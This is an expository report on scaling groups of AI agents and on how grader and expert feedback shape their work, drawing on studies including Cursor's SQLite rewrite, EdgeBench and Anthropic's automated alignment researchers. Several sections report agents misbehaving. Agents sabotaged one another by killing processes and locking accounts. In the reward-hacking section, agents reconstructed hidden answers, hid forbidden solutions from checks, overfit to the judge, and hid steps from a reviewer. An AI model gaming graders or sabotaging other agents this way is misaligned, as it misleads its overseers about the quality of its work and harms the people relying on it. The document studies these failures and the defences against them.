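### Cursor's two attempts at SQLite

Cursor tested its groups on a task with a much clearer definition of success. The agents had to write a new version of SQLite, a widely used database engine, in the programming language Rust, working from SQLite's 835-page manual. They had no internet access and couldn't see the original program, its source code or its tests. Cursor then used a test that the agents didn't know about, running millions of database queries with known answers and scoring the fraction that the new engine got right.

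An earlier version of Cursor's system had done poorly on this task. Cursor ran the old and new versions with the same four combinations of planner and worker models and the same time limit. After four hours, the old version scored 11% to 77% and the new one 73% to 85%. The new version did better with every combination, and all four of its runs later reached 100%.

In the runs with the model Grok 4.5, most of the old group's activity seems to have been agents interfering with one another. The group made 68,000 commits, or saved changes, at roughly 70 times the new group's pace, and Cursor paused the run just before the two-hour mark.

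| | Old organisation | New organisation |
|---|---|---|
| Merge conflicts | More than 70,000 in under two hours | Fewer than 1,000 in four hours |
| Conflicts in the most contested file | 7,771 | 47 |
| Code packages | 54, including three for SQL | 9 |

The three SQL packages are an example of what Lin calls split-brain design, in which planners with no information about each other build the same thing in different ways. In the new version, planners must ensure that no two branches of the tree decide the same question. They record their decisions in shared documents, and code that depends on a decision refers to its document. If two planners contradict each other, another agent reconciles the documents.

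Workers had a different problem: when two of them changed the same file, they tended to overwrite each other's change or abandon their own, so Cursor now has a neutral agent merge both changes. Some files also grew enormous because every worker added a little and nobody was responsible for the overall size. Workers can now flag such a file, and the system blocks changes to it until another agent has split it up.

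Agents were also too reluctant to change core code. Cursor now lets a worker break it deliberately and leave a comment explaining why. Code that relied on the old design then fails to build, and the agents that hit those errors read the comment and update their own parts.

The results are good evidence that organisation matters, since both versions of Cursor's system used the same models and had the same time limit. They don't show which of the changes helped, because Cursor made them all at once. They also don't show that a large group beats a single agent, because the scores are only for those two versions.

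Cursor also sells the product it was testing, and it chose the models. It wanted to include GPT-5.6 Sol but left it out after runs spiralled out of control, so the finding that every combination improved covers only models that already worked with Cursor's prompts. As with MirrorCode, the models may also have memorised the program's public source code during training.

With Fable 5 as planner, the old and new groups both eventually passed the whole test, but the old group's code was 64,305 lines long and the new group's was 9,908. Shorter code is usually easier to maintain, so a customer might care more about this difference in length than about the scores at four hours.

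Runs of the new version cost between $1,339 and $10,565. The most expensive used GPT-5.5 throughout, and its workers alone cost $9,373. The cheapest used Opus 4.8 as planner and the inexpensive Composer 2.5 as worker. Its workers cost only $411, although they used the great majority of the tokens. The run with Fable 5 as planner and Composer workers cost substantially more. Fable 5 used so few tokens that its planning cost slightly less than Opus 4.8's, but its workers used several times as many tokens.

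### Groups that make the same mistake

Copies of one model tend to make the same errors, and in a large group their identical choices can also conflict. When 30 of Anthropic's agents began work on a game at the same moment, 18 created a branch (a separate working copy of the code) with the same name. In another experiment, Anthropic asked a group of agents to each build something impressive. Over half chose one of two kinds of program, and those with similar projects ran into similar failures even though they could have warned one another.

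The damage is worse when agents share a limited resource. Anthropic had agents manage jobs on a system with fixed capacity and gave them no other way to coordinate. Each agent tried to get its own jobs accepted by repeating its requests, up to 30 times a second. In one run, the agents made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. A forum where agents can agree on rules may prevent this, though Anthropic says that depends on the model and the prompt.

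Agents that communicate can still fail to use the right information. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent also knew facts that the others didn't, which together favoured the right one. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups running the other models did so only 17–36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time.

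Agents given conflicting instructions can end up sabotaging one another. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, without telling them about one another. The agents assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began killing one another's processes and locking one another's accounts. Mythos 5 agents ended 98% of 120 such conflicts with a truce, but most conflicts between Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 agents ended by force or not at all. A planner that assigns incompatible tasks could cause the same kind of conflict in a large group.

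### What happens when only the group size changes

The best way to test group size is to add agents while keeping the model and task fixed. OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) compares one GPT-5.6 Sol agent with four working together. With four agents, the score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, from 90.4% to 92.2% on the web-research test BrowseComp, and from 71.2% to 74.3% on the security test SEC-Bench Pro. In Kim and colleagues' study, centralized teams did worse than one agent on an earlier version of Terminal-Bench, but those teams had tiny budgets. OpenAI's four agents used more tokens than one, so the gains of about 2 to 3 points don't show that a team is the best use of the extra compute.

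OpenAI's main argument for using teams of agents is speed. Brown says that on some benchmarks four agents finish in half the time at twice the cost, and that 16 agents follow a similar pattern with slightly lower efficiency. Web research is well suited to being split among agents and mathematics fairly well suited, but Brown expects that writing a novel would be poorly suited.

*Amdahl's law*, a standard result in computing, gives the limit. If a fraction p of the work can run in parallel and the rest has to happen in order, then n workers speed up the whole job by a factor of

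1 / ((1 − p) + p/n).

| Share that can run in parallel | 4 agents | 16 agents | 10,000 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.1 times as fast | 6.4 | 10.0 |
| 50% | 1.6 | 1.9 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

Amdahl's law predicts that even when 90% of the work can run in parallel, going from 16 agents to 10,000 doesn't double the speed. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026) compared the law's predictions with the results of real teams on three coding tasks. Each task had a highly parallel, a mixed and a mostly serial version. Teams generally gained most on the highly parallel versions, as the law predicts, but the gains also depended on the model.

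The law assumes that coordination adds no overhead. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), token use grew with the square of the number of agents, and accuracy typically rose to a peak and then fell. On abstract algebra and formal logic, accuracy fell from the start. Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, lost 27.45% of its accuracy on these subjects when the number of agents increased from one to eight.

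Group size also matters differently depending on how the task combines the agents' work. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) tests 13 open models in teams of up to 30, using a classification from the psychology of human groups. In a disjunctive task, one correct member is enough, so the chance of success can follow the pass@k formula as long as the group recognises the right answer. In a compensatory task, the group averages its members' estimates. If independent estimates have a spread σ and all share a bias b, the typical error of the average of n estimates is

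√(b² + σ²/n).

If agents' estimates have a random spread of 10 and a shared bias of 5, the typical error of their average is 11.2 for one agent, 5.3 for 30 and 5.0 for 10,000. Adding agents reduces the random error but not the shared bias.

### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

The largest group of agents with a published result worked on mathematics. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and one of the Millennium Prize Problems asks whether a smooth flow can break down, with speeds growing without limit in a finite time. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that about 10,000 agents proved in 88 hours that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. GPT-6 Astra then spent 17 hours translating the proof into Lean, where a computer checked every step.

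Agents working on the problem wrote about 130 billion tokens and sent 2.7 million messages. If all of this came from the winning group, each agent on average wrote 13 million tokens and sent 270 messages, or about three an hour. If every agent had messaged every other agent once, they would have sent about 100 million messages, so the group avoided the quadratic growth in communication that limits smaller teams. Each agent worked mostly alone and wrote nearly 50,000 tokens for each message it sent.

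Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI puts the cost of the run's computation at several million dollars, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*. The programmer Simon Willison calculates that the 300 billion tokens OpenAI's agents wrote on all the problems they attempted would cost $15 million at GPT-6 Astra's public prices. At the same rate, the tokens they wrote on Navier–Stokes would cost $6.5 million.

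OpenAI's researchers steered the work throughout. They gave different groups of agents different versions of the question. After nearly 100 agents solved a related problem on the Euler equations in about 50 hours, the researchers moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and showed them that solution. They also switched the agents to a better version of the model during the run. They used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others. TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026) reports that OpenAI researcher Dan Roberts compares this to a bumblebee carrying pollen between the groups.

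The agents could also build on a strategy that the mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Credit for the result is in dispute. Tristan Buckmaster, who was working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, has suggested that OpenAI benefited from work the two did using OpenAI's models. OpenAI says it saw none of that work before its release.

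Because a computer checked the proof, the system can't have picked a wrong answer that looked right, which is a risk with huge numbers of attempts. The proof also shows that 10,000 agents can work on one problem without coordination failures stopping them. At the average speed of these agents, a single agent would have needed a century to write as many tokens as the group wrote in four days.

It is unclear whether the problem needed so much compute, because OpenAI has not tried it with just one agent for comparison. Brown calls the result one data point. He attributes the success mainly to a very strong general model, and less than 10% of it to the use of many agents. He told Patel that "we don't have very good science on multi-agent scaling" at this size.

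Measurements on small teams aren't enough to determine how much faster 10,000 agents are than one. Suppose that four agents are twice as fast as one. Under Amdahl's law, two thirds of the work can then run in parallel, and 10,000 agents would be only three times as fast as one. But if speed keeps doubling whenever the number of agents quadruples, 10,000 agents would be 100 times as fast. A single agent would have needed 11 days in the first case and a year in the second. Brown's remark about 16 agents fits the second pattern better, but that pattern may not hold up to 10,000 agents.

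One success is also weak evidence of how reliably such a group succeeds. A system that works only 5% of the time could still succeed on its first try. OpenAI's agents attempted every open Millennium Prize Problem, along with several others, and the researchers then concentrated on the one that looked most promising. The result therefore reflects the choice of problem as well as the group's ability.

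A proper comparison would test groups of 100, 1,000 and 10,000 agents on several problems, with the same model, hints and total number of tokens for each group. Brown says that a full experiment at this scale would cost too much, and suggests measuring groups of 64, 128 and 256 to find the trend. Bertalanič and Fortuna propose starting with an even cheaper small pilot to estimate whether more agents would still add independent evidence or the group has reached a ceiling. Navier–Stokes is no longer a good test, because future models may have been trained on the proof.

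## Feedback from automatic graders

An automatic grader can change what an agent does next only if it gives feedback during the run. How much the feedback helps depends on what information it contains.

### What each kind of signal reveals

Suppose an agent has to find a hidden whole number between 1 and 1,000. If the grader returns only "right" or "wrong", each wrong guess rules out one number, and the agent needs about 500 guesses on average. If the grader returns the distance to the hidden number, the agent can guess 1, learn that the guess is off by 616, and submit 617.

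On real tasks, an agent can use a right-or-wrong signal to decide whether to stop or try something else. With a numerical reward, it can also see whether a change helped, so it can keep the changes that raise the score, even without understanding why they work, and undo the rest. With a detailed diagnosis, such as an error message, the name of a failed test or a separate score for each part of the work, it can find the faulty part and repair it without changing the rest.

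The number game also shows the risk that an agent can get a perfect score, here by submitting 617, when it has demonstrated only the ability to add.

### Right or wrong against no information

In their main experiment, McFadyen and colleagues gave half of the runs oracle feedback and the other half a neutral acknowledgement. The table shows how many percentage points each half gained from its first submission to its best result.

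| Benchmark | Gain with neutral acknowledgement | Gain with oracle feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 9.3 | 25.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 12.7 | 16.0 |
| HealthBench | 12.7 | 15.7 |
| TerminalBench | 8.4 | 12.4 |
| FrontierMath | 5.3 | 7.5 |

Oracle feedback had a statistically significant effect only on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro. The other three differences are in the same direction but could be due to chance.

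On Humanity's Last Exam, the reported gains and ratios imply that both halves started at about 24%. The runs with oracle feedback ended near 50% and the others near 33%. Agents given the neutral acknowledgement nearly always settled on one answer and repeated it until the run ended. Learning that an answer is wrong gives an agent a reason to look for another, but about nine in ten of the runs that failed with oracle feedback also ended in repetition, apparently because the agents had run out of alternatives.

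Oracle feedback seems to help mainly by keeping agents searching. It didn't reliably lead them to the answer in fewer submissions. Successful runs on Humanity's Last Exam and SWE-Bench Pro used slightly more submissions with it. On TerminalBench, though, agents reached 90% of their total gain by the fifth submission with oracle feedback, compared with the fourteenth without it.

### When guessing counts as solving

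An agent that has narrowed a question to ten equally likely answers has a 10% chance of being right on its first submission. With oracle feedback, it is certain to find the right answer by its tenth, without having learned anything else about the subject. On Humanity's Last Exam, the agents had no tools and needed 13 submissions to reach 90% of their gain. Their final score therefore roughly measures how often the right answer was among the dozen or so an agent could come up with. A user without an answer key would get the right answer much less often.

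Another condition, in which the scaffold required a different answer each time but gave the agents no feedback, would show how much of the gain comes from persistence alone.

Guessing works far less well on SWE-Bench Pro, because an agent is very unlikely to write code that passes the tests by chance. If the second patch passes after the first fails, the agent has probably found a real fault. The gain on this benchmark is therefore better evidence of ability, but oracle feedback accounts for only 3.3 points of it, perhaps because the agents could already run the code themselves.

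McFadyen and colleagues consider oracle feedback most realistic where something outside the model can check the work, such as a running program, a proof checker or the output of a tool. It is less realistic for open-ended expert judgement. A doctor with an unusual patient can't submit 13 diagnoses and find out which one is right. Programmers often have tests, but a test for a newly reported fault may not exist until someone understands it.

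### Local tests and a hidden judge

*EdgeBench* (2026), a benchmark from ByteDance's Seed research group, gives agents both quick feedback they can produce themselves and slower feedback from a hidden judge. Its 134 tasks cover science, software, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. Agents get at least 12 hours for each task, and human experts spent an average of 57.2 hours on each.

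The agent works in a container (an isolated computing environment) that holds the task's files and some local tests, which it can run any number of times. When the agent submits its work, a server copies it into a second container that holds the hidden test cases. The judge there returns the feedback the task allows, which may be a score, a list of failed tests or comments against a set of criteria. The agent can keep working after it submits, but it usually has to wait before it can submit again. The server also grades the work at fixed intervals without showing the agent the result, so the researchers can follow its progress between submissions.

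Local tests are fast, but they may not measure exactly what the judge measures. ByteDance's researchers found that weaker agents often trusted their local tests too much. These agents also changed several unrelated things at once, which makes it hard to tell which change raised or lowered the score. Stronger agents kept a copy of their best version, made one focused change at a time and undid it if the judge's score fell.

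The main results count the best score so far, which would rise with more attempts even if the agent learned nothing. To test for learning, the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.8 a total of 12 hours on each of 17 tasks, under two conditions. In one, the agent worked continuously and kept its files and feedback history. In the other, it made six two-hour attempts, starting from scratch each time, and the researchers counted the best result. The continuous run scored 43.0 and the restarts scored 36.1, so repeated sampling can't explain all of the continuous run's score.

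*EdgeBench* attributes the 6.9-point difference to experience. Some of it may come from saved time, because each restart has to read the files and build a first version again. A continuous run in which the judge gave no feedback would show how much of the gain comes from the feedback. The experiment also tested only one way of dividing the time, and two six-hour attempts might have done better than six two-hour attempts.

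A separate test ran Claude Opus 4.8 on 42 tasks with context windows of 200,000 and 1 million tokens. The larger window raised the score by 5.8 points after two hours and by 4.4 points after twelve. This suggests that its main benefit was not better memory of long runs, because that advantage should have grown with time.

### Reconstructing a gravitational wave

One EdgeBench task shows how an agent uses detailed feedback. The agent has to reproduce the analysis in the first paper to report a gravitational wave, a ripple in space from two merging black holes. It starts from the raw data of two detectors, H1 and L1. The judge scores five parts of the work.

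| Part | Share of the total score |
|---|---|
| Waveform at each of the two detectors | 15% each |
| Spectrogram (signal strength by time and frequency) at each detector | 20% each |
| Speed and separation of the black holes (a single score) | 30% |

An agent running GPT-5.5 raised its best score from 42.8 to 67.0 over 12 hours and 224 submissions. Only 27 of those submissions improved the best score by at least 0.1 points.

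The agent spent its first 11 submissions getting a complete analysis to work and replacing a noisy estimate of the signal's frequency, which added 4.5 points. It then broke the mismatch between its waveforms and the published ones into smaller problems, such as the signal's timing and the alignment of the two detectors. Over 40 submissions, this raised the best score to 52.3.

Further changes to the signal processing did not help. The separate scores, unlike a single overall score, let the agent see that the largest remaining gap was in the speed and separation of the black holes, so it turned to its estimate of their masses. In one hour, it made 17 submissions and raised the speed and separation score from 64.2 to 89.0. That score counts for 30% of the total, so the gain added about 7.4 points to the total.

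In the last hours, the agent did not change its model of the black holes but corrected the H1 waveform, whose score rose from about 47 to 95. This added about 7 more points to the overall score. These late corrections may have improved the analysis or only fitted it more closely to the judge's reference curves. It is impossible to tell which from this case, because the same judge guided the agent and gave the final score.

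### Search guided by a reward function

In EdgeBench, the agent decides what to do with a score, whereas in an evolutionary search, the software around the model determines this. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) introduced the best-known evolutionary search system of this kind.

1. A user writes a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluator, which runs any candidate program and returns a score.
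2. The system picks some of the better programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
3. A language model writes a changed version.
4. The evaluator runs the new program and scores it.
5. The system stores the program with its score, and the better ones become the starting points for later changes.

The loop repeats hundreds or thousands of times. It can make progress even if most changes fail, because the evaluator rejects the failures and later changes build on the successes, whereas independent attempts can't build on one another.

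In *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, Georgiev, Gómez-Serrano and colleagues (2025) tested AlphaEvolve on 67 mathematical problems. They mostly had it write programs that search for a solution, and gave each program a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best solution so far. One slow call to the language model could then start a low-compute search through millions of candidates. The system matched the best known result in most cases and beat it in several.

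They also found that, on one problem, runs with 20 parallel threads beat the published record much sooner than runs with 2, but made more model calls in total. A cheaper model needed about twice as many calls as a more expensive one. Its price per token was 15 to 30 times lower, so it would have cost roughly 7 to 15 times less overall if the calls were of similar length. On a harder problem, the cheaper model never found the most elaborate solutions.

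How solutions are scored affects the search as much as the amount of compute does. In one problem, the goal is to arrange cylinders so that every cylinder touches every other. If the evaluator only counts touching pairs, moving two cylinders closer together doesn't raise the score until they touch. Georgiev and colleagues instead used a score based on the distances between cylinders, and the search became faster and more successful.

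Writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. Georgiev and colleagues usually set up a problem within a few hours, but the subject experts described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) spent many months finding the constraints and rewards that led AlphaEvolve to valid solutions.

AlphaEvolve suits tasks where people already want to improve a specific number. Google used it to find a scheduling rule that recovers an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. A follow-up, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), reports that a logistics company improved the efficiency of its delivery routes by 10.4%. In both cases, the score is close to the actual goal, so grading doesn't require an answer key.

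Ablation tests, in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what they contribute, suggest that the details of the search also matter. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared a full evolutionary system with a basic one on packing 26 circles into a square. The basic version needed more than twice as many evaluations to do as well.

### Experiments between gradings

In most of these systems, the model writes each candidate in a single request and can't run anything before the evaluator does. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single request with an agent that can run up to ten experiments of its own before each submission and keeps the record of its earlier attempts throughout the search.

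To find out what the experiments add, the researchers ran an otherwise identical version without experiments. They also ran OpenEvolve, an open-source version of AlphaEvolve. One task was to write a rule for packing items, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. The table shows how far the number of bins exceeded a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs, so lower is better.

| Model | Agent with experiments | Agent without experiments | OpenEvolve |
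|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% | 5.5% | 5.7% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% | 6.3% | 5.5% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% | 6.0% | 6.1% |

On this task, the evaluator returns only scores, and the agent couldn't see the test cases that decided them, so it had to create its own and diagnose the problem itself. In one run, it generated 400 sequences of items and looked at where the standard rule wastes space. Bins with less than 20 units left, too little for even the smallest item, accounted for 58% of the waste. The agent wrote a rule that accounts for this and tuned it on its own sequences. Its first submission, using this rule, cut the excess from 6.6% to 5.4%.

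The agents with experiments also did better on new test cases that none of the systems had seen. On bin packing and a factory-scheduling task, with three models each, they matched OpenEvolve's final result within 20 gradings in five of the six cases, while OpenEvolve had up to 180. But the experiments add their own cost, and they made the search several times as expensive as the version without them. At equal cost, the agents with experiments still did better in bin packing, but in scheduling they caught up only after spending about as much as a complete run without experiments, or more.

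*Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) describes Vesper, another evolutionary system that uses coding agents. Peng and colleagues report that Vesper, too, did better at a fixed token budget with more reasoning on fewer candidates than with more candidates.

### Agents that do alignment research

Anthropic has applied the same method to research on AI safety. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked agents to find ways of training a strong model with only a weaker model's labels. This stands in for the problem of people supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score was

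(result − weak model's result) / (ceiling − weak model's result),

where the ceiling is what the strong model achieves when it trains on correct labels. A score of 0 means no improvement on the weak model, and 1 means that the method closed the whole gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 reached 0.97 in five days, after 800 hours of combined work that cost about $18,000. The agents shared their findings on a forum and could submit predictions as often as they liked. They never saw the test labels, but every score they received was computed on the test data, so the 0.97 is the best result on data they had also used to guide their search.

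Results in other settings were weaker. Wen and colleagues tried two of the agents' methods on new kinds of data. One worked on both mathematics and code, and the other only on mathematics. A third idea, tried on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, added 0.5 points, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect that they set this test up badly, but they also say that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the data and models the agents worked with.

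In a later project, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), agents running Claude Opus 4.8 trained small models to avoid ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. They received scores on three to five safety benchmarks, and the researchers kept one more benchmark secret.

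The overall score was the geometric mean of the improvements, which is zero if any one benchmark fails to improve. Improvements of 90%, 90% and 0% have an ordinary average of 60%, but a geometric mean of 0. An agent therefore can't make up for neglecting one benchmark by fitting another very closely. Methods disqualified for damaging the model's general abilities didn't count.

Scores rose steadily on all ten problems, and on each one the top method also beat the untrained model on the secret benchmark. When agents had only one benchmark to optimise, the improvement didn't carry over to the secret one. It seems to be much harder to score well by accident or by a trick on several different measures of the same goal than on one.

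The agents also beat ideas from 28 human researchers. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents' best method closed 85% of the gap to perfect behaviour, while the best human idea closed 20%. But each human had up to eight hours to propose an idea and no chance to test and revise it, whereas the agents received scores for roughly 150 methods. Much of the difference may come from this feedback. The agents needed an average of 6.4 hours to overtake the best human idea.

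### When the score rises and the work gets worse

An agent's best score can overstate how good its method is even if the agent behaves honestly. If 150 methods are equally good and each measurement has a random error of about 2 points, the highest score will be about 5 points too high on average, because the search picks the measurement with the largest upward error. A fresh test of the selected method removes this bias, which Chen, Wen and Kirchner acknowledge in their agents' best scores.

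The more serious problem arises when some attempts score well by exploiting a fault in the grader. Suppose an honest attempt is equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 100, and its score reflects its true quality. One attempt in a hundred exploits the fault, scores 100 and is worthless. The system keeps the highest-scoring attempt.

| Attempts | Average measured score of the winner | Average true quality of the winner |
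|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.5 | 49.5 |
| 10 | 91.8 | 82.2 |
| 100 | 99.6 | 36.2 |
| 1,000 | 100.0 | Almost 0 |

For the first ten attempts, the measured score is a good guide to quality, because the system mostly chooses between attempts that don't trigger the grader's bug. After that, the chance that some attempt triggers the bug grows faster than the best legitimate attempt improves, and more compute makes the actual result worse. The measured score does not show this decline. Researchers call this over-optimisation.

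Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the effect in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human judgement and trained smaller ones to imitate it. They then generated n answers to a question, chose the one that an imitator rated highest and checked it against the large model. As n grew, the true score followed the curve

true score = d × (α − β × d), with d = √(ln n − (n − 1)/n).

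Here d measures how far selection has moved the answers from what the language model would normally write, and α and β depend on the imitator. The true score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, while the imitator's rating keeps rising. The decline takes many attempts to appear because d only doubles, from about 1.2 to 2.4, when n goes from 10 to 1,000. Selecting with larger imitators, or ones trained on more data, gave better true scores. The experiments tested single answers from language models, not agents, but agents now make hundreds of graded attempts in one run and can study the grader as they go.

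### How agents game graders

*Reward hacking* means raising the score by violating the task's intent instead of getting better at the task. Examples in *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) include editing the grader, making up results, writing the expected outputs into a program and deleting runs that would lower an average.

ByteDance's researchers looked for such behaviour in their agents' transcripts while building EdgeBench. The comparison is the best honest solution in the first two cases below, and the same kind of work averaged over many tries in the last two.

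| Task | What the agent did | Score it obtained | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting the flow of a fluid | Worked out the hidden answers from more than 400 error reports | 1.000 | 0.165 |
| Writing a program generator | Put a forbidden solution in a folder that the checks skipped | 0.980 | 0.121 |
| Making a two-legged robot walk | Tuned it to the one course on which the judge tested it | 301.5 | About 12 |
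| Playing the dungeon game NetHack | Made its play more random and submitted 311 times | 1,501 | 484 |

Like the agent in the number game, the fluid-flow agent worked out the answers from its feedback. The judge reported the size of the error on each case, and the agent treated these reports as equations, solved them and submitted a table of answers. The NetHack agent found that a lucky run could raise its best-so-far score, so it chose a strategy whose results varied more, which broke no explicit rule.

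All four cases come from development and deliberate stress tests. They show how large the distortion can be, but not how often it happens. The researchers revised or removed the affected tasks before producing the official results.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 trajectories, or about 38, and excluded those. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance, built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hidden a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer. The true rate could be higher, since the figure covers only the cheating that monitoring caught. Even a small share of such attempts can have a large effect, because a search for the highest score tends to select them.

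In the earlier project, Wen and colleagues saw agents do well on mathematics and code without using the weak model's labels. On mathematics, the agents found that the most common answer to a question was often correct. On code, they grouped the solutions by the model that had probably written them and identified which groups contained more errors. They also tried different random seeds and kept the ones that scored best.

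Limiting the number of submissions did little to stop this. The agents chose their submissions more carefully but used the same tricks, unless the limit was as low as about ten submissions in hundreds of hours. A limit that strict would also remove most of the feedback that honest work depends on.

Other defences change what the agent can learn from the grader. ByteDance's researchers now test each walking robot on many hidden courses, and they combine or withhold detailed results that could give away the answers. When a program fails, Peng and colleagues return only the type and location of the error, so that error messages can't leak facts about the hidden data. Vesper uses a second agent to read each new program and reject any that exploit the evaluator, so that later programs don't build on them.

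Vague feedback makes it harder for agents both to game the grader and to fix real problems in their work. In the gravitational-wave task, the GPT-5.5 agent found its largest gain because the judge scored each part separately, but separate scores also let the fluid-flow agent reconstruct the answers. Letting agents run their own experiments can ease this tradeoff. In bin packing, agents that did so found the cause of the wasted space without any details from the grader. They also needed far fewer graded submissions, which gives an agent fewer chances to fit its work to the grader's faults.

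## Feedback from human experts

An automatic grader measures only what its designers built it to measure. A human expert can also suggest a better starting idea, work out why an attempt failed, judge quality where no test exists, or decide that the agent is working on the wrong problem. For example, OpenAI's researchers working on Navier–Stokes moved agents to the most promising problem and passed ideas between groups.

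Experts give feedback slowly, though. The agent that reconstructed the gravitational wave made 224 submissions in 12 hours. An expert who spent five minutes on each would need almost 19 hours. Agents therefore get only a few rounds of human feedback, and their results depend heavily on how well they use each one.

### Judging quality without a test

Automatic tests can check that a computer game starts and that the keys work, but they can't easily measure how good the game is. *AAAWorld* (Zhou, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared human and automatic feedback on games. In each of two scaffolds, Codex and OpenCode, GPT-6 Astra built 15 small 3D games modelled on commercial ones. It then revised each game three times with each of four kinds of feedback, in separate branches. Playtesters who didn't know which feedback the agent had received scored each version from 0 to 100, where 100 matches the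 commercial game. The first versions averaged about 41.

| What the agent received before each revision | Change in playtesters' score | Change in automatic score |
|---|---|---|
| The same general instructions for every game | −0.25 | +2.30 |
| An automatic report on a checklist of up to 41 functions | −3.35 | +3.97 |
| Short critiques from experienced developers | +3.21 | +2.51 |
| Players' ratings and comments | +5.06 | +2.93 |

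The automatic reports raised the automatic checklist score most but made the games worse. The first versions already scored about 88 on the checklist, and among games that score 80 or more, checklist scores have almost no correlation with playtesters' scores (rank correlation 0.03). Fixing the remaining checklist items also damaged things that worked. The playtesters graded each game on four aspects, such as stability and playability. Of the 88 grades that were acceptable at the start, 80 still were after three rounds of player feedback, but only 60 after three automatic reports.

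Part of the advantage of player feedback may come from raters who had already commented on the same game and liked seeing their requests met. Such raters gave 159 of the 420 final ratings in the player-feedback branch. When Zhou and colleagues left them out, the lead over automatic reports fell from 8.9 to 3.7 points in Codex and from 7.9 to 5.0 in OpenCode. If the average in the automatic branch stayed the same, games revised with player feedback were no better than the first version in Codex and about 2 points better in OpenCode. The harm from automatic reports is therefore better established than the size of the benefit from player feedback.

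Scores generally rose through the last round in the player branch, but peaked at the third version and then dipped in the developer branch. Three revisions are too few to show where the scores in either branch would settle.

### What a diagnosis has to contain

A diagnosis helps if it contains something the agent couldn't have worked out alone. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) tests this by having models translate English requirements into a formal logic. Four models scored 9.6 to 26.5 points higher when they were told which part of the translation was wrong than when they were told only that it was wrong and asked to try again.

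The critic also has to know what good work requires. *Seq@K* (2026) tests this on a benchmark that grades answers against a list of criteria. When critics could see the list, their feedback helped answers meet many more of the criteria they had failed than independent retries did, but without the list it helped only about as much as retries. In coding, Claude Sonnet 4.6 needed much less help. Learning only that its program had failed raised its score 17 to 26 points above independent attempts, because it could work out the reason itself.

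### Why good feedback isn't enough

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much models can improve with almost perfect feedback. A model answers a question. If the answer is wrong, a second model, which has the correct answer and often the full solution, explains the mistake without revealing the answer. The first model then tries again, using all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them, for up to ten rounds. The study tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking, and three Llama models on nine sets of questions. Since a model revises only wrong answers, its score can't fall.

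After ten rounds of detailed feedback, Llama 4 Maverick solved 73.3% of problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points more than when it was told only that its answers were wrong. But most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds, and no model reached the achievable score, which Jiang and colleagues define as the score of an ideal model that acts on all the feedback. This score can be below 100% because some of the feedback was faulty. The best models finished 15–25% below it on AIME and 3–8% below on GPQA, a set of hard science questions.

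Each GPQA question has four options, so a model that never repeated a rejected answer would get every question right by its fourth attempt. With only right-or-wrong feedback, however, Maverick was still at 85.9% after ten rounds. On other multiple-choice tests, the researchers saw models keep choosing the same one or two options.

The researchers looked for the cause of this resistance but mostly ruled out possible explanations. Models were no more resistant to feedback when they had been confident in their first answer, when the question concerned a well-known subject, or when the solution took more steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, so handing a question to another model may work better than an eleventh round of feedback. Making the answers more random barely helped. Generating 25 answers and discarding those already rejected helped more, but didn't close the gap.

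Later work finds the same problem in stronger models. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026), GPT-5 and three Gemini 2.5 models made only limited use of a teacher's comments on four sets of hard problems. *What Drives Interactive Improvement from Feedback?* (2026) separates the use of feedback from the benefit of extra attempts. Giving a model its own feedback helped little more than simply asking it to revise, while feedback from the strongest outside teachers helped substantially more. The model's ability to use feedback mattered more than which teacher gave it, so a better expert can only partly make up for an agent that uses advice badly.

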